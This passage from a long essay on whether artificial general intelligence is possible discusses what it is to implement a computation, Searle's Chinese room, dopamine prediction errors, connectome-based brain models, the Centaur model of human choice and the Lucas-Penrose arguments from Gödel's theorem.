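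So Chalmers adds that the program's state must have many parts, each corresponding to a separate region of the object. The parts must also affect one another as the program specifies, whatever combination of states they are in. An object could still meet these conditions without really implementing the program if each part recorded the state of all the others, but a three-part object of this kind would triple in size at every step. After 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers admits that false implementations remain logically possible and that his definition needs a further condition, which he had not found.

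Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, gives up Putnam's full conclusion and defends a weaker one, that over a limited time every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a program does on one particular run. Chalmers already grants something close to this, but he and Bishop disagree about whether it matters. If a system's experience depends on its computation, and its computation depends partly on what it would have done with other inputs, then disconnecting an idle part could change the experience. Chalmers credits the philosopher Tim Maudlin with raising this problem and says it needs separate treatment.

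This puzzle doesn't arise for performance, because ability mostly means being able to handle inputs other than the ones that actually occurred. Someone could label a rock's states to match every move of a grandmaster's last game, but the rock still couldn't play another game.

Bishop and Nasuto give an example with ordinary labels. A certain electronic gate outputs 5 volts when both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The gate computes "and" if 5 volts means "true", but "or" if 0 volts means "true". They conclude that what a device computes depends on an observer. Chalmers accepts that one object can implement several algorithms, but denies that it can implement them all. In any case, relabelling the voltages does not change them, so a motor connected to the gate would start and stop at the same moments on either reading.

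### Computing mechanisms

The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini instead explains what distinguishes computers from rocks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of his account, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions, like the parts of a heart or an engine. One of the system's functions must be to process things such as strings of digits according to a rule. The rule must not depend on what the system is made of, so either gears or transistors could implement it.

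On Piccinini's account, a rock does not compute because its parts have no functions. A stomach's parts do have functions, but what it does to food depends on the food's chemistry, so it should fail the requirement about materials. The account also allows for mistakes. A faulty calculator that shows 5 for 2 + 2 has miscomputed, whereas on a pure mapping account it has correctly computed something else.

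Piccinini (2015) also argues, in *Physical Computation*, that a computation need not represent anything. If he is right, he has an answer to Searle's objection that physical states are symbols only for someone who interprets them, because a computer's states would not have to be symbols.

In 2024 Anderson and Piccinini added a requirement that excludes the rock in a different way. Each physical state must carry exactly as much information about what the computation will do next as the program's state does. If we know that the two-state machine is in A, we can infer only that B comes next, but if we know that the rock is in s3, we can infer exactly how far through the run it is, so the rock's state carries too much information.

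Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, objects that the requirement about materials is either too broad or excludes the computations that neurons supposedly perform. Excluding those would be a problem for anyone using the account to show that brains compute. Bishop and Nasuto add that physics alone does not determine where a system ends or which differences between its states count.

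The argument for AGI does not require settling this dispute, because Byrnes's test does not rely on a theory of implementation. If surgeons connected the remaining 0.2 per cent of neurons to Searle's wall, the patient would die, however anyone labelled the wall's molecules.

### The Chinese room

The most famous objection to the idea that a mind is a program comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He was responding to programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned, and storms out without paying. Schank's programs could answer questions such as whether the man ate the hamburger, even when the answer wasn't in the story. Supporters of what Searle calls "strong AI" held that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the story. Searle had no objection to "weak AI",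 which treats computers only as useful tools for studying the mind.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing. He looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and passes them back. He doesn't know that the sheets contain stories and questions, or that his replies are answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, whatever the program and whatever runs it.

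The standard answer, which Searle calls the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system, including the rulebook and scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle responds that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Chalmers replies that the causal organisation in the man's brain is separate from the one among the symbols, and that we should expect two minds, just as one computer can run two programs. Searle thinks this begs the question. He has a point, since the reply gives no independent reason to believe in the second mind. But his story shows only that the man doesn't understand Chinese, which his opponents never disputed.

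Other critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle answers that the camera would only send the man more symbols he doesn't understand. Others proposed a program that simulates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responds by imagining the man operating a network of water pipes with a connection for every synapse, and he sees no understanding in the man, the pipes or the two together. He thinks the simulation copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the brain's power to produce mental states. Chalmers reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by imagining neurons replaced with chips.

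One objection is that we judge other people's understanding only by their behaviour. Searle replies that the issue is what we attribute to people, not how we know they have it. He accepts that future machines of a different kind might have whatever powers the brain has. He considers the brain a machine that thinks, so he holds that machines can think, but not just because they run a program.

### Performance and consciousness

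Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the room gives the right answers, since a room that gave bad answers would not count against anyone's theory. He says that a system could match a native speaker's inputs and outputs and still understand nothing. The argument therefore does not challenge premise 1, which concerns only how good the answers, plans and decisions are.

The Chinese room argument challenges the further claim that a machine with the right program would understand anything or be conscious. Understanding and consciousness are separate, and a machine could have one without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the example of a robot that is about as conscious as a dog but doesn't understand language.

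A follower of Searle could still reject premise 5, which defines general intelligence by what a system can do, by arguing that intelligence requires real understanding. But the machine would have the same abilities even if we didn't call it intelligent.

Searle compares thinking to lactation and photosynthesis. Nobody expects a computer simulation of either to yield milk or sugar, and Searle argues that we should not expect a simulation of the brain to yield a mind either. Byrnes's test answers this only in part. The rest of the body gets signals from the brain, and a computer can send signals. But the brain may also produce experience, which a simulation might not yield, just as it yields no milk. Müller mentions the possibility that minds are a special case, in which modelling one does produce one. A reader of Byrnes's post asked whether the "radio-mind" could enjoy a nice cup of tea. If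 Byrnes is right, the person would order the tea, drink it and praise it. Searle and Chalmers disagree about whether there would be any enjoyment.

### If consciousness affects behaviour

This separation of performance from consciousness works only if a machine can produce the right behaviour without being conscious, and Bishop and Nasuto argue that it may not be able to. They hold that consciousness depends on metabolism. A living body continually rebuilds itself, so it has something at stake, and hunger matters to it in a way that nothing matters to a computer. They also regard computation as only a description that observers apply to physical processes.

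So far this view concerns only consciousness, but they add that if consciousness has causal power over the physical world, no purely computational system could reproduce everything a conscious person does. Computation alone could then not achieve AGI, which they define as replicating human intelligence in every domain of life. They grant that language models reason, compose and translate, often as well as competent people. The limit would apply to whatever abilities depend on the causal power of consciousness.

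Bishop and Nasuto describe three proposals for how the mind might influence the brain. Nerve endings release their chemical messengers partly by chance, and the neurophysiologist John Eccles, with Karl Popper and later Friedrich Beck, suggested that the mind changes the odds of release without adding energy. Penrose and Stuart Hameroff appeal to quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons. Tom Froese proposes that experience makes a difference when the laws of physics allow several outcomes. Bishop and Nasuto treat none of the three as established, and they call the microtubule proposal highly contested.

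For any such proposal to put human performance beyond computers, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Consciousness changes the signals that leave the brain. If it never does, a machine without it could behave in the same way.
2. The changes follow no rule that a program could carry out. If they did follow one, a program could apply the rule without being conscious.
3. Chance cannot produce the same effect. If messenger release always fits the probabilities that physics predicts, a random-number generator will do as well. The mind would have to push events, over many synapses, away from those probabilities, and experimenters could in principle detect that.
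4. People need these changes to do some tasks well, and no other method works for those tasks. A pocket calculator does sums better than its owner, presumably without experiencing anything.

Bishop and Nasuto do not establish all four. Their own theory makes the second harder to defend, because they hold that each episode of consciousness *is* some physical process in a living body. Its effects are then the effects of that process, and a program could reproduce them unless the physics is uncomputable. They object that computation has no causal powers because it is only a description, but a computer running a program is a physical object, and its voltages can drive a motor or a muscle.

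They also cite a mathematical result by the biologists Robert Rosen and Aloisius Louie, which they take to prove that no accumulation of mechanical parts can produce and repair itself as a living thing does. Even if that is right, the result concerns what makes something alive, not which signals it can send. In Byrnes's test, the patient's body also still digests food and gets hungry, and the hunger signals still reach the computer.

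Of the three proposals, Penrose and Hameroff's addresses the second condition most directly, because it includes the claim that human mathematical insight goes beyond any algorithm.

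## What studies of brains and behaviour show so far

Byrnes predicted that the ideas in algorithms textbooks would be the right ones for understanding the brain. Researchers have been testing this for decades by studying small parts of thinking separately.

### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, argued in 1982 that an information-processing system can be explained at three levels. The top level is what the system computes and why. The middle level is the procedure it uses, including how it represents its inputs and outputs. The bottom level is the physical material that carries out the procedure.

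The marble machine and the woman with the pencil match at the top level, because both add binary numbers. They differ in material and procedure. She deals with each column once, while the marbles add the 1s one at a time and sometimes tip the same rocker twice. Nobody could tell from a list of correct answers which procedure was used, but mistakes are more informative. If she says that 1011 plus 0110 is 1101, she is probably adding column by column and forgetting to carry.

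### Reward prediction error

The best-known finding that connects all three levels concerns learning from rewards. At the top level, the animal has to predict how much reward is coming. Computer scientists developed a procedure for this in the 1980s, called temporal-difference learning. At each moment it calculates an error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *V*(now) is the reward the learner expected from the situation it is leaving, and *V*(next) is what it expects from the situation it is entering. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to *V*(now) to improve its next prediction.

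Suppose a monkey sees a light, then hears a tone, then gets juice worth 1. All its predictions start at 0, the discount factor γ is 1, and it corrects each prediction by half the error. The light comes on at random times, so the prediction just before the light stays at 0.

| Trial | δ at light | δ at tone | δ at juice | New *V*(light) | New *V*(tone) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
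| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Next trial, no juice | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

On the first trial the juice is a complete surprise. On the second, the tone predicts 0.5, so the error at the tone is 0 + 0.5 − 0, and the light's prediction rises by half of that. Over many trials the error moves back from the juice to the light. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is negative at the moment it was due.

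Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, matched this rule to recordings from monkeys' neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine. These cells fire a burst when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once the monkey has learned that a signal predicts the juice, the cells fire the burst at the signal and respond little to the juice itself. If the juice doesn't come, they fire less than usual at about the time it was due. This dip is the most striking part of the match because nothing happens at that moment to trigger it. Schultz (2015), in the review *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, also describes prediction-error signals in some neurons of the striatum, the amygdala and the frontal cortex.

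The match is not perfect, since some dopamine neurons also respond to movement. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported that different dopamine neurons in mice respond as if rewards were being compared with different predictions, some high and some low, which suggests that the brain learns a range of possible rewards instead of one average. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong and colleagues argued that dopamine release in mice fits a different rule better, one in which the animal works backwards from a reward to what might have caused it.

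These rivals are algorithms too, so the dispute is about which algorithm the cells carry out. A larger gap is that the rule takes "light" and "tone" as given and doesn't explain how a brain divides a busy street, or a conversation, into situations it can attach predictions to.

### Wiring maps

Another approach starts from the brain's physical structure and tries to work up to behaviour. A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and the connections, or synapses, between them. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024).

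The model represents each neuron almost entirely by its voltage. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it connects to, in proportion to the strength of each connection. The direction depends on which chemical messenger the firing neuron probably uses. A neuron's voltage leaks back towards its resting level, but if enough impulses arrive close together, it reaches a threshold and the neuron fires.

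The researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons and recorded which others fired. The model accurately predicted which neurons in real flies respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs to extend its proboscis to feed, even though it leaves out most of a neuron's chemistry. This suggests that wiring largely determines some behaviours, which fits the argument from function. But extending a proboscis towards sugar is close to a reflex, so the result may not hold for the many fly behaviours that are less automatic.

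How far this has got in other animals is the subject of Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They reserve the word "emulation" for a model that behaves like the original *because* it reproduces the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary would be only a simulation in their terms. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. Here is where mapping and recording stood in September 2025:

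| Animal | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded at once |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | About ten complete nervous systems | About half the neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brains imaged, tracing under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | A female brain; a male brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | About a million neurons, or 1% of the brain |
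| Human | About 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain | Very small areas, in patients |

People have fully proofread only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in the cubic millimetre of human brain tissue. But the cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects, and teams working on mice now aim to map 10 mm³, or 2 to 3 per cent of the mouse brain.

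Recording what neurons do is harder, because the animal has to be alive. Nobody has yet recorded every impulse from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal. The method that covers the most cells usually takes between 1 and 30 readings a second, too few to catch individual impulses in many types of neuron. Most maps also don't show which receptors and other proteins sit at each synapse, and these help determine its strength. Researchers can track only a few of the hundreds of chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave, and most models leave these chemicals out.

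Scientists published the wiring of the worm C. elegans in 1986. It has only about 300 neurons, yet the best models still reproduce only particular behaviours. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody can yet reliably work out what a neuron does from its wiring alone, and it is still unclear which biological details a faithful emulation needs.

### What a working brain reveals about resources

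A human brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly what a dim light bulb uses. This shows that human-level thinking is physically possible at that power in brain tissue, but not that silicon could do the same.

The inherited instructions are also short. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds. At two bits a letter, that is about 775 megabytes, less than many phone apps. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain, detailed enough to trace its wiring, would fill at least 2 zettabytes, more than two trillion times as much. Most of that data would be redundant, but the comparison suggests that building something that grows and learns could take far less information than copying an adult. The genome is not a complete program, however, because it works only inside a living cell, and the brain it helps to build needs years of experience before it can do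 much.

The best-known estimate of the computing power required comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy that drew on consultations with more than 30 experts. It measures computing power in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetical operations per second on numbers with a decimal point. One of its four methods counts the signals that pass through synapses. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on about 0.1 to 1 impulses a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If each signal takes 1 to 100 operations to model, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

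Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software, and put less than a 10 per cent chance on needing more than 10²¹. A single high-end AI chip can already do about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. If he is roughly right, computers are fast enough for premise 3, the claim that some computer could run the algorithm at a useful pace. But his two figures differ by a factor of a million, and both assume the right software, which would still have to be found.

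Copying a brain would probably take more computing than matching its performance. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron. At the same rates, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. The memory alone would require about 4,500 to 9,000 of today's largest AI chips, at 288 gigabytes each. That would be a large data centre, but a big company could afford it. If a faithful copy has to include much more of the brain's chemistry, these figures are far too low.

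### Centaur

Psychologists can also model behaviour directly, without studying the brain. The most ambitious attempt is Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Binz, Akata and colleagues built it by further training Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta, to predict the next choice a participant would make in a psychology experiment. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. A typical passage tells the participant to choose between two slot machines, then lists each choice and what it won.

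The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored it by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives more probability to what people chose. Centaur scored 0.44 on average, against 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. This means Centaur typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, and the specialised models about 57 per cent. It beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had one. Llama without the extra training scored 0.58, so a model trained on ordinary text was nearly as good as the psychologists' models.

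Centaur also predicted people's choices well in some experiments that differed from those in its training data. The training data included an experiment about spaceships hunting for treasure, and Centaur still predicted choices well when another study replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. It also did so for an experiment with three slot machines, although it had been trained only on versions with two or with more than three.

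Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that predicting someone's next choice is easier than behaving like them. In a game where one slot machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, and the rates swap after 50 goes, people notice and change machines. A program that always predicts they will repeat their last choice will be right on nearly every go, because people rarely switch from one go to the next. But if the program plays by itself, repeating its own last choice, it will stay with the bad machine forever.

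When Centaur played by itself, it switched only weakly, and on some runs it never switched at all. This test compared Centaur with a simple learning program using the rule δ = *r* − *V*, not with people. Another slot-machine task did include human data. People explore more in that task when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored much as people do on this task and earned about as much, 54.1 points against 52.8 for people. An average score can evidently be close to the human one even when the pattern of choices is not. In a card-sorting test outside its training, Centaur made many more errors than people.

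*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested Centaur with altered prompts on four tasks where it had done especially well. Centaur still beat the specialised models when the instructions were removed, and when they were replaced by an order always to press J. On two of the tasks, it beat them even when given only the list of keys that people had pressed. The order to press J is not a very fair test, because anyone predicting a participant who plainly isn't obeying it should ignore it too. The result from the list of keys is more damaging, because it shows that on some tasks, habits such as repeating or alternating are enough to beat the specialised models. Centaur did do better with the real instructions, so it was making some use of them.

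The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur, an AI model said to simulate the human mind, and found that its short-term memory and reaction times were unlike people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, a news story reposted by Kritik Bakis, reports that Centaur recalls up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that even a model that passed such tests might explain nothing. In Marr's terms, Centaur imitates the output without explaining the procedure.

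Psychologists care a great deal about explanation, but premise 1 requires only that a program perform as well as a person. The memory result isn't a problem for the premise either, since remembering more digits than a person can is hardly a failure of intelligence. Namazova's results are more relevant, because a program that can't detect a change in its luck performs worse than a person.

### Programs that search for programs

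Other researchers look for models small enough for people to understand. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained very small neural networks on the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. For monkeys, rats and mice, networks with one to four units predicted choices better than more than 30 classical models did. For people, the best networks had 5 to 20 units. These networks are still tiny, but the tasks were also simple, with at most six possible actions. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, used a language model to write and improve programs, which beat the best existing models of a reward-learning task in each of three species.

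Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, automated the experiments as well. Their system, AutoCog, designs an experiment for which two theories make different predictions, recruits people online, and rewrites the theory that did worse. Participants chose between two products after seeing which experts recommended each one and how reliable each expert was. Over ten experiments with 250 people, the best theory's mean squared error fell from 0.093 to 0.0097, so its predictions of the share of people who would pick a product were typically off by about 10 percentage points, down from about 30.

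In the winning theory, people raise each expert's reliability to some power *k* and add the results, and *k* differs from person to person. Suppose one expert with reliability 0.9 likes product A, while two with reliabilities 0.7 and 0.6 like product B.

- If *k* is 0, every expert counts equally and B wins by 2 to 1.
- If *k* is 1, B wins by 1.3 to 0.9.
- If *k* is 5, A wins by 0.59 to 0.25, because the best expert now outweighs the other two together.

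Psychologists had treated these as three separate strategies. The theory also beat the older ones on data from an earlier study by other researchers.

In a second run, experts gave scores instead of simple recommendations, and AutoCog proposed that an extra point matters more at the low end of the scale. The team preregistered its predictions and tested them on new people. Participants preferred the low-end advantage 58 per cent of the time, clearly more than half. The team also predicted that shifting all the scores upward would weaken people's preferences, but the evidence for this was much weaker. The preference fell only from 77.4 to 74.5 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change included zero.

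The hardest tasks in this line of work are the grid puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers, because a mistake can reveal the procedure that produced it, as a forgotten carry does in addition. They had a language model edit a few lines of a correct program until it produced the exact wrong grid a person had drawn.

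This worked for 49.1 per cent of 7,402 wrong attempts. The resulting programs tended to be simpler than the correct ones. On one puzzle, the correct rule tries eight rotations and reflections to find which fits, while the programs that matched two common wrong answers used a fixed one. The method can shorten programs but not lengthen them, so some simplification was inevitable. To measure how much, the researchers ran the same procedure on correct answers. On the puzzles with human-written solutions, programs for wrong answers were 19.1 per cent shorter than the originals, against 5.2 per cent for right answers, so most of the simplification seems to come from the people rather than the method.

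### From tested tasks to a whole person

Even an exact match may not identify the rule in someone's head. LeGris and colleagues found a median of two different programs for each wrong grid they could reproduce, and they note that the programs do not describe how people arrived at their rules. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, warn that automated searches often optimise for accurate predictions rather than psychological plausibility. They had to add a separate check to reject implausible models.

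The tasks are also a skewed sample of what people do. Experimenters need tasks that fit on a screen, take a few minutes and end in a key press or a grid that a computer can score. Such tasks use the parts of thinking that look most like algorithms, so success with them is weaker evidence about the rest of thinking than one might expect from the number of experiments.

Programs that each match behaviour on one task don't together make a model of a whole person. One program might match a woman's choices between slot machines, another her choice of products and a third her mistakes on grid puzzles. But she also understands the instructions for each task, gets bored, decides to do something else and leaves, and nobody has written a program that does all of this. These studies also don't test the mathematical insight that Penrose thinks is beyond any algorithm.

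## The argument from mathematics: whether Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not algorithms

Penrose's claim that mathematical insight goes beyond any algorithm rests on a theorem Gödel published in 1931. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had already used it in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) to argue that no machine can be an adequate model of the mind. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas is right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans, even in principle. That would make Premise 1 false.

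### The theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all so exact that a program can check any proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states that any consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some statement about whole numbers neither proved nor disproved. (Gödel's own proof needed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra condition in 1936.)

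Gödel's proof turns formulas into numbers. If the symbol 0 has code 1 and the symbol = has code 3, the formula 0 = 0 gets the number 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270, which is the product of the first three primes, each raised to the code of the corresponding symbol. Factorising 270 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number too. Calculation can then determine whether one number codes a proof of the formula coded by another, and the formal system can express this relation in its own arithmetic.

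Some formulas have a blank, such as "□ is even". Gödel constructed one that amounts to this:

*No number codes a proof of the sentence made by taking formula number □ and filling its blank with □.*

This formula has its own number, *g*. Filling its blank with *g* gives a sentence, G, about the result of filling the blank in formula number *g* with *g*. That result is G itself, so G is true if and only if the system contains no proof of G.

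Suppose the system did prove G. Some number would then code the proof, and the system could check this by calculation and prove that such a number exists, which contradicts G. So if the system is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

The system can itself prove that if it is consistent, then G is true. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which is impossible for a consistent system of this kind. Such a system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

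### Lucas's argument

Lucas reasons as follows:

1. Every machine corresponds to a formal system. The statements it can produce as true are the theorems of that system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, its system has a Gödel sentence that the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A person can see that this sentence is true.
4. So a person can do something that the machine cannot, whichever machine anyone proposes, and no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

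An opponent might add the Gödel sentence to the machine's axioms, but the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Even a machine that keeps adding such sentences forever must follow some rule, so it too has a Gödel sentence. Turing had written in 1950 that beating one machine in this way was a "petty triumph", since nobody could beat all machines at once. Lucas answered that he did not need to, because a single difference between the mind and each machine, however trivial, is enough to show that they are not the same.

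Step 2 is Gödel's theorem, which nobody disputes. Step 3 is much weaker. Gödel's proof lets a person see that G is true *if* the system is consistent, but the machine can prove that too. Putnam pointed out in 1960 that to do better than the machine, the person must know that the system is consistent.

Most mathematicians are sure that the ordinary arithmetic of whole numbers is consistent, but mathematicians have trusted inconsistent systems before. Gottlob Frege had spent years on a system meant to provide a foundation for arithmetic when Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that past bugs in the core of Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, allowed proofs that 0 = 1. People generally learn to trust a system by using it and looking for faults, and nobody has had the chance to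 do this with a system that describes a whole human mind.

Lucas replies that people are fallible rather than inconsistent. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, but people who contradict themselves do not go on to assert every statement, and when they notice the contradiction, they withdraw something. He thinks people can reasonably assert, on informal grounds, that they are consistent apart from their mistakes. This describes sensible people fairly, but Gödel's theorem applies to exact systems, and nobody has an exact rule for separating a person's mistakes from the rest of what they assert. Lucas also needs to explain why a machine could not rely on informal grounds if a person can.

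### Machines that make mistakes

Turing saw a problem with step 1 years before Lucas wrote. In a 1947 lecture he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems put no limit on a machine that is not expected to be infallible.

For example, a simple program can start with the answer "never stops" for any other program, then run that program and change the answer to "stops" if it stops. The answer changes at most once, and the final answer is always right. But while the other program is still running, nobody can tell whether the current answer is final. Putnam and E. Mark Gold described trial-and-error procedures of this sort in 1965.

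A formal system is consistent if and only if a program that searches it for a contradiction never stops. So the trial-and-error program eventually settles on the right answer about whether any given formal system is consistent, which no consistent formal system can do. This does not solve the halting problem, because a solution must give an answer that is known to be final.

Lucas considered machines that correct themselves and concluded that Gödel's theorem still applies to them. His conclusion holds if some algorithm can list exactly the statements that the machine ends up accepting. No algorithm can do that for the trial-and-error program, even though the program follows fixed rules. The program is far too simple to model a mathematician, but mathematicians also change their minds, and the statements they finally accept need not correspond to any formal system either.

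Step 4 treats a machine's inability to assert some truth as a difference between machines and people. C. H. Whiteley's reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), calls the argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". Whiteley's best-known example is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, and this presumably does not make him a machine.

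A person asserts only finitely many things in a lifetime, and some program prints exactly those. The difference that Lucas describes could therefore appear only between a machine and an idealised person who never dies. Premise 1 is about the answers, plans and decisions of real people.

### Penrose's two versions

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose applied the theorem to mathematicians as a community:

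1. Suppose mathematicians judge whether statements are true by following some algorithm.
2. They can see that the algorithm is sound, meaning that everything it certifies is true.
3. Gödel's method then gives them a statement that they can see is true but that the algorithm cannot certify.
4. So they are not following that algorithm.

Step 2 assumes that mathematicians could recognise their own algorithm. Penrose defended it by saying that mathematics is built from simple steps that anyone can check, not a vast dogma beyond human understanding. But the steps in a proof can be simple even if the process by which a brain finds and accepts them is not. Zanichelli and colleagues' figures imply 1.3 petabytes for even a simplified brain simulation, which would take a person about 1.6 million years to read at 25 characters a second without sleep. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967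 that Lucas's reasoning shows at most that, if a person is a Turing machine, she cannot know which one.

Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) includes a more ingenious version, in which nobody has to recognise anything:

1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a mathematician is F. That is, the formal system F yields exactly the mathematical statements that she could establish beyond doubt.
2. She knows that whatever she establishes beyond doubt is true. So if she is F, then F is sound, and it stays sound if the statement "she is F" is added as an axiom. Call the enlarged system F′.
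3. A sound system is consistent, so the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. She has just derived that sentence from the supposition that she is F. But F′ contains everything she can derive in this way, so F′ proves its own Gödel sentence, which is impossible.
5. So she is not F, whichever system F is.

Chalmers objected in 1995 that the fault lies in the claim to know one's own soundness. To illustrate his point, suppose someone knows that whatever she establishes beyond doubt is true, and consider the sentence "She will never establish this sentence beyond doubt." If she established it, it would be true, so she would never establish it, which is a contradiction. She can therefore conclude that she will never establish it. But that is what the sentence claims, so she has now established it beyond doubt, which contradicts her conclusion.

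The contradiction arises even though we have not assumed that she is an algorithm. It would also arise for a mind that no algorithm could copy, if that mind claimed to know that its most careful reasoning is never wrong. So the contradiction in Penrose's argument does not show that "she is F" is the assumption to give up.

### Gödel's own conclusion

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every machine or some problems in arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable for people. His argument concerns all the statements of arithmetic that people could ever prove, given unlimited time and no mistakes. If no algorithm can list these statements, the mind surpasses every machine. If some algorithm can, its Gödel sentence is true but people could never prove it. Gödel's example of an unsolvable problem was whether a certain kind of equation has a solution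 in whole numbers.

Gödel believed that minds surpass machines, because he thought human reason could in principle answer every question it can clearly pose. But he did not think he had proved this. He told the logician Hao Wang that a machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it, but that they could not prove the equivalence. Gödel's theorem is compatible with premise 1 if some truths of arithmetic are permanently out of human reach.

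### A short program that nobody can settle

Some people make the argument with programs instead of proofs, claiming that a person can work out whether any given program will stop. Lucas (2003) explains in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* that Turing's theorem, which this version uses, is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies directly to machines, but that he preferred Gödel's because it raises questions about truth.

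The claim sounds plausible when the program is an obvious endless loop. Here is a harder one:

1. Start with the number 8 and a counter at 0.
2. If the number is even, add 2 to the counter. If it is odd, subtract 1 from the counter, unless the counter is already at 0, in which case stop.
3. Multiply the number by 1.5, round down, and go back to step 2.

| Number | Even or odd | Counter afterwards |
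|---|---|---|
| 8 | even | 2 |
| 12 | even | 4 |
| 18 | even | 6 |
| 27 | odd | 5 |
| 40 | even | 7 |
| 60 | even | 9 |
| 90 | even | 11 |
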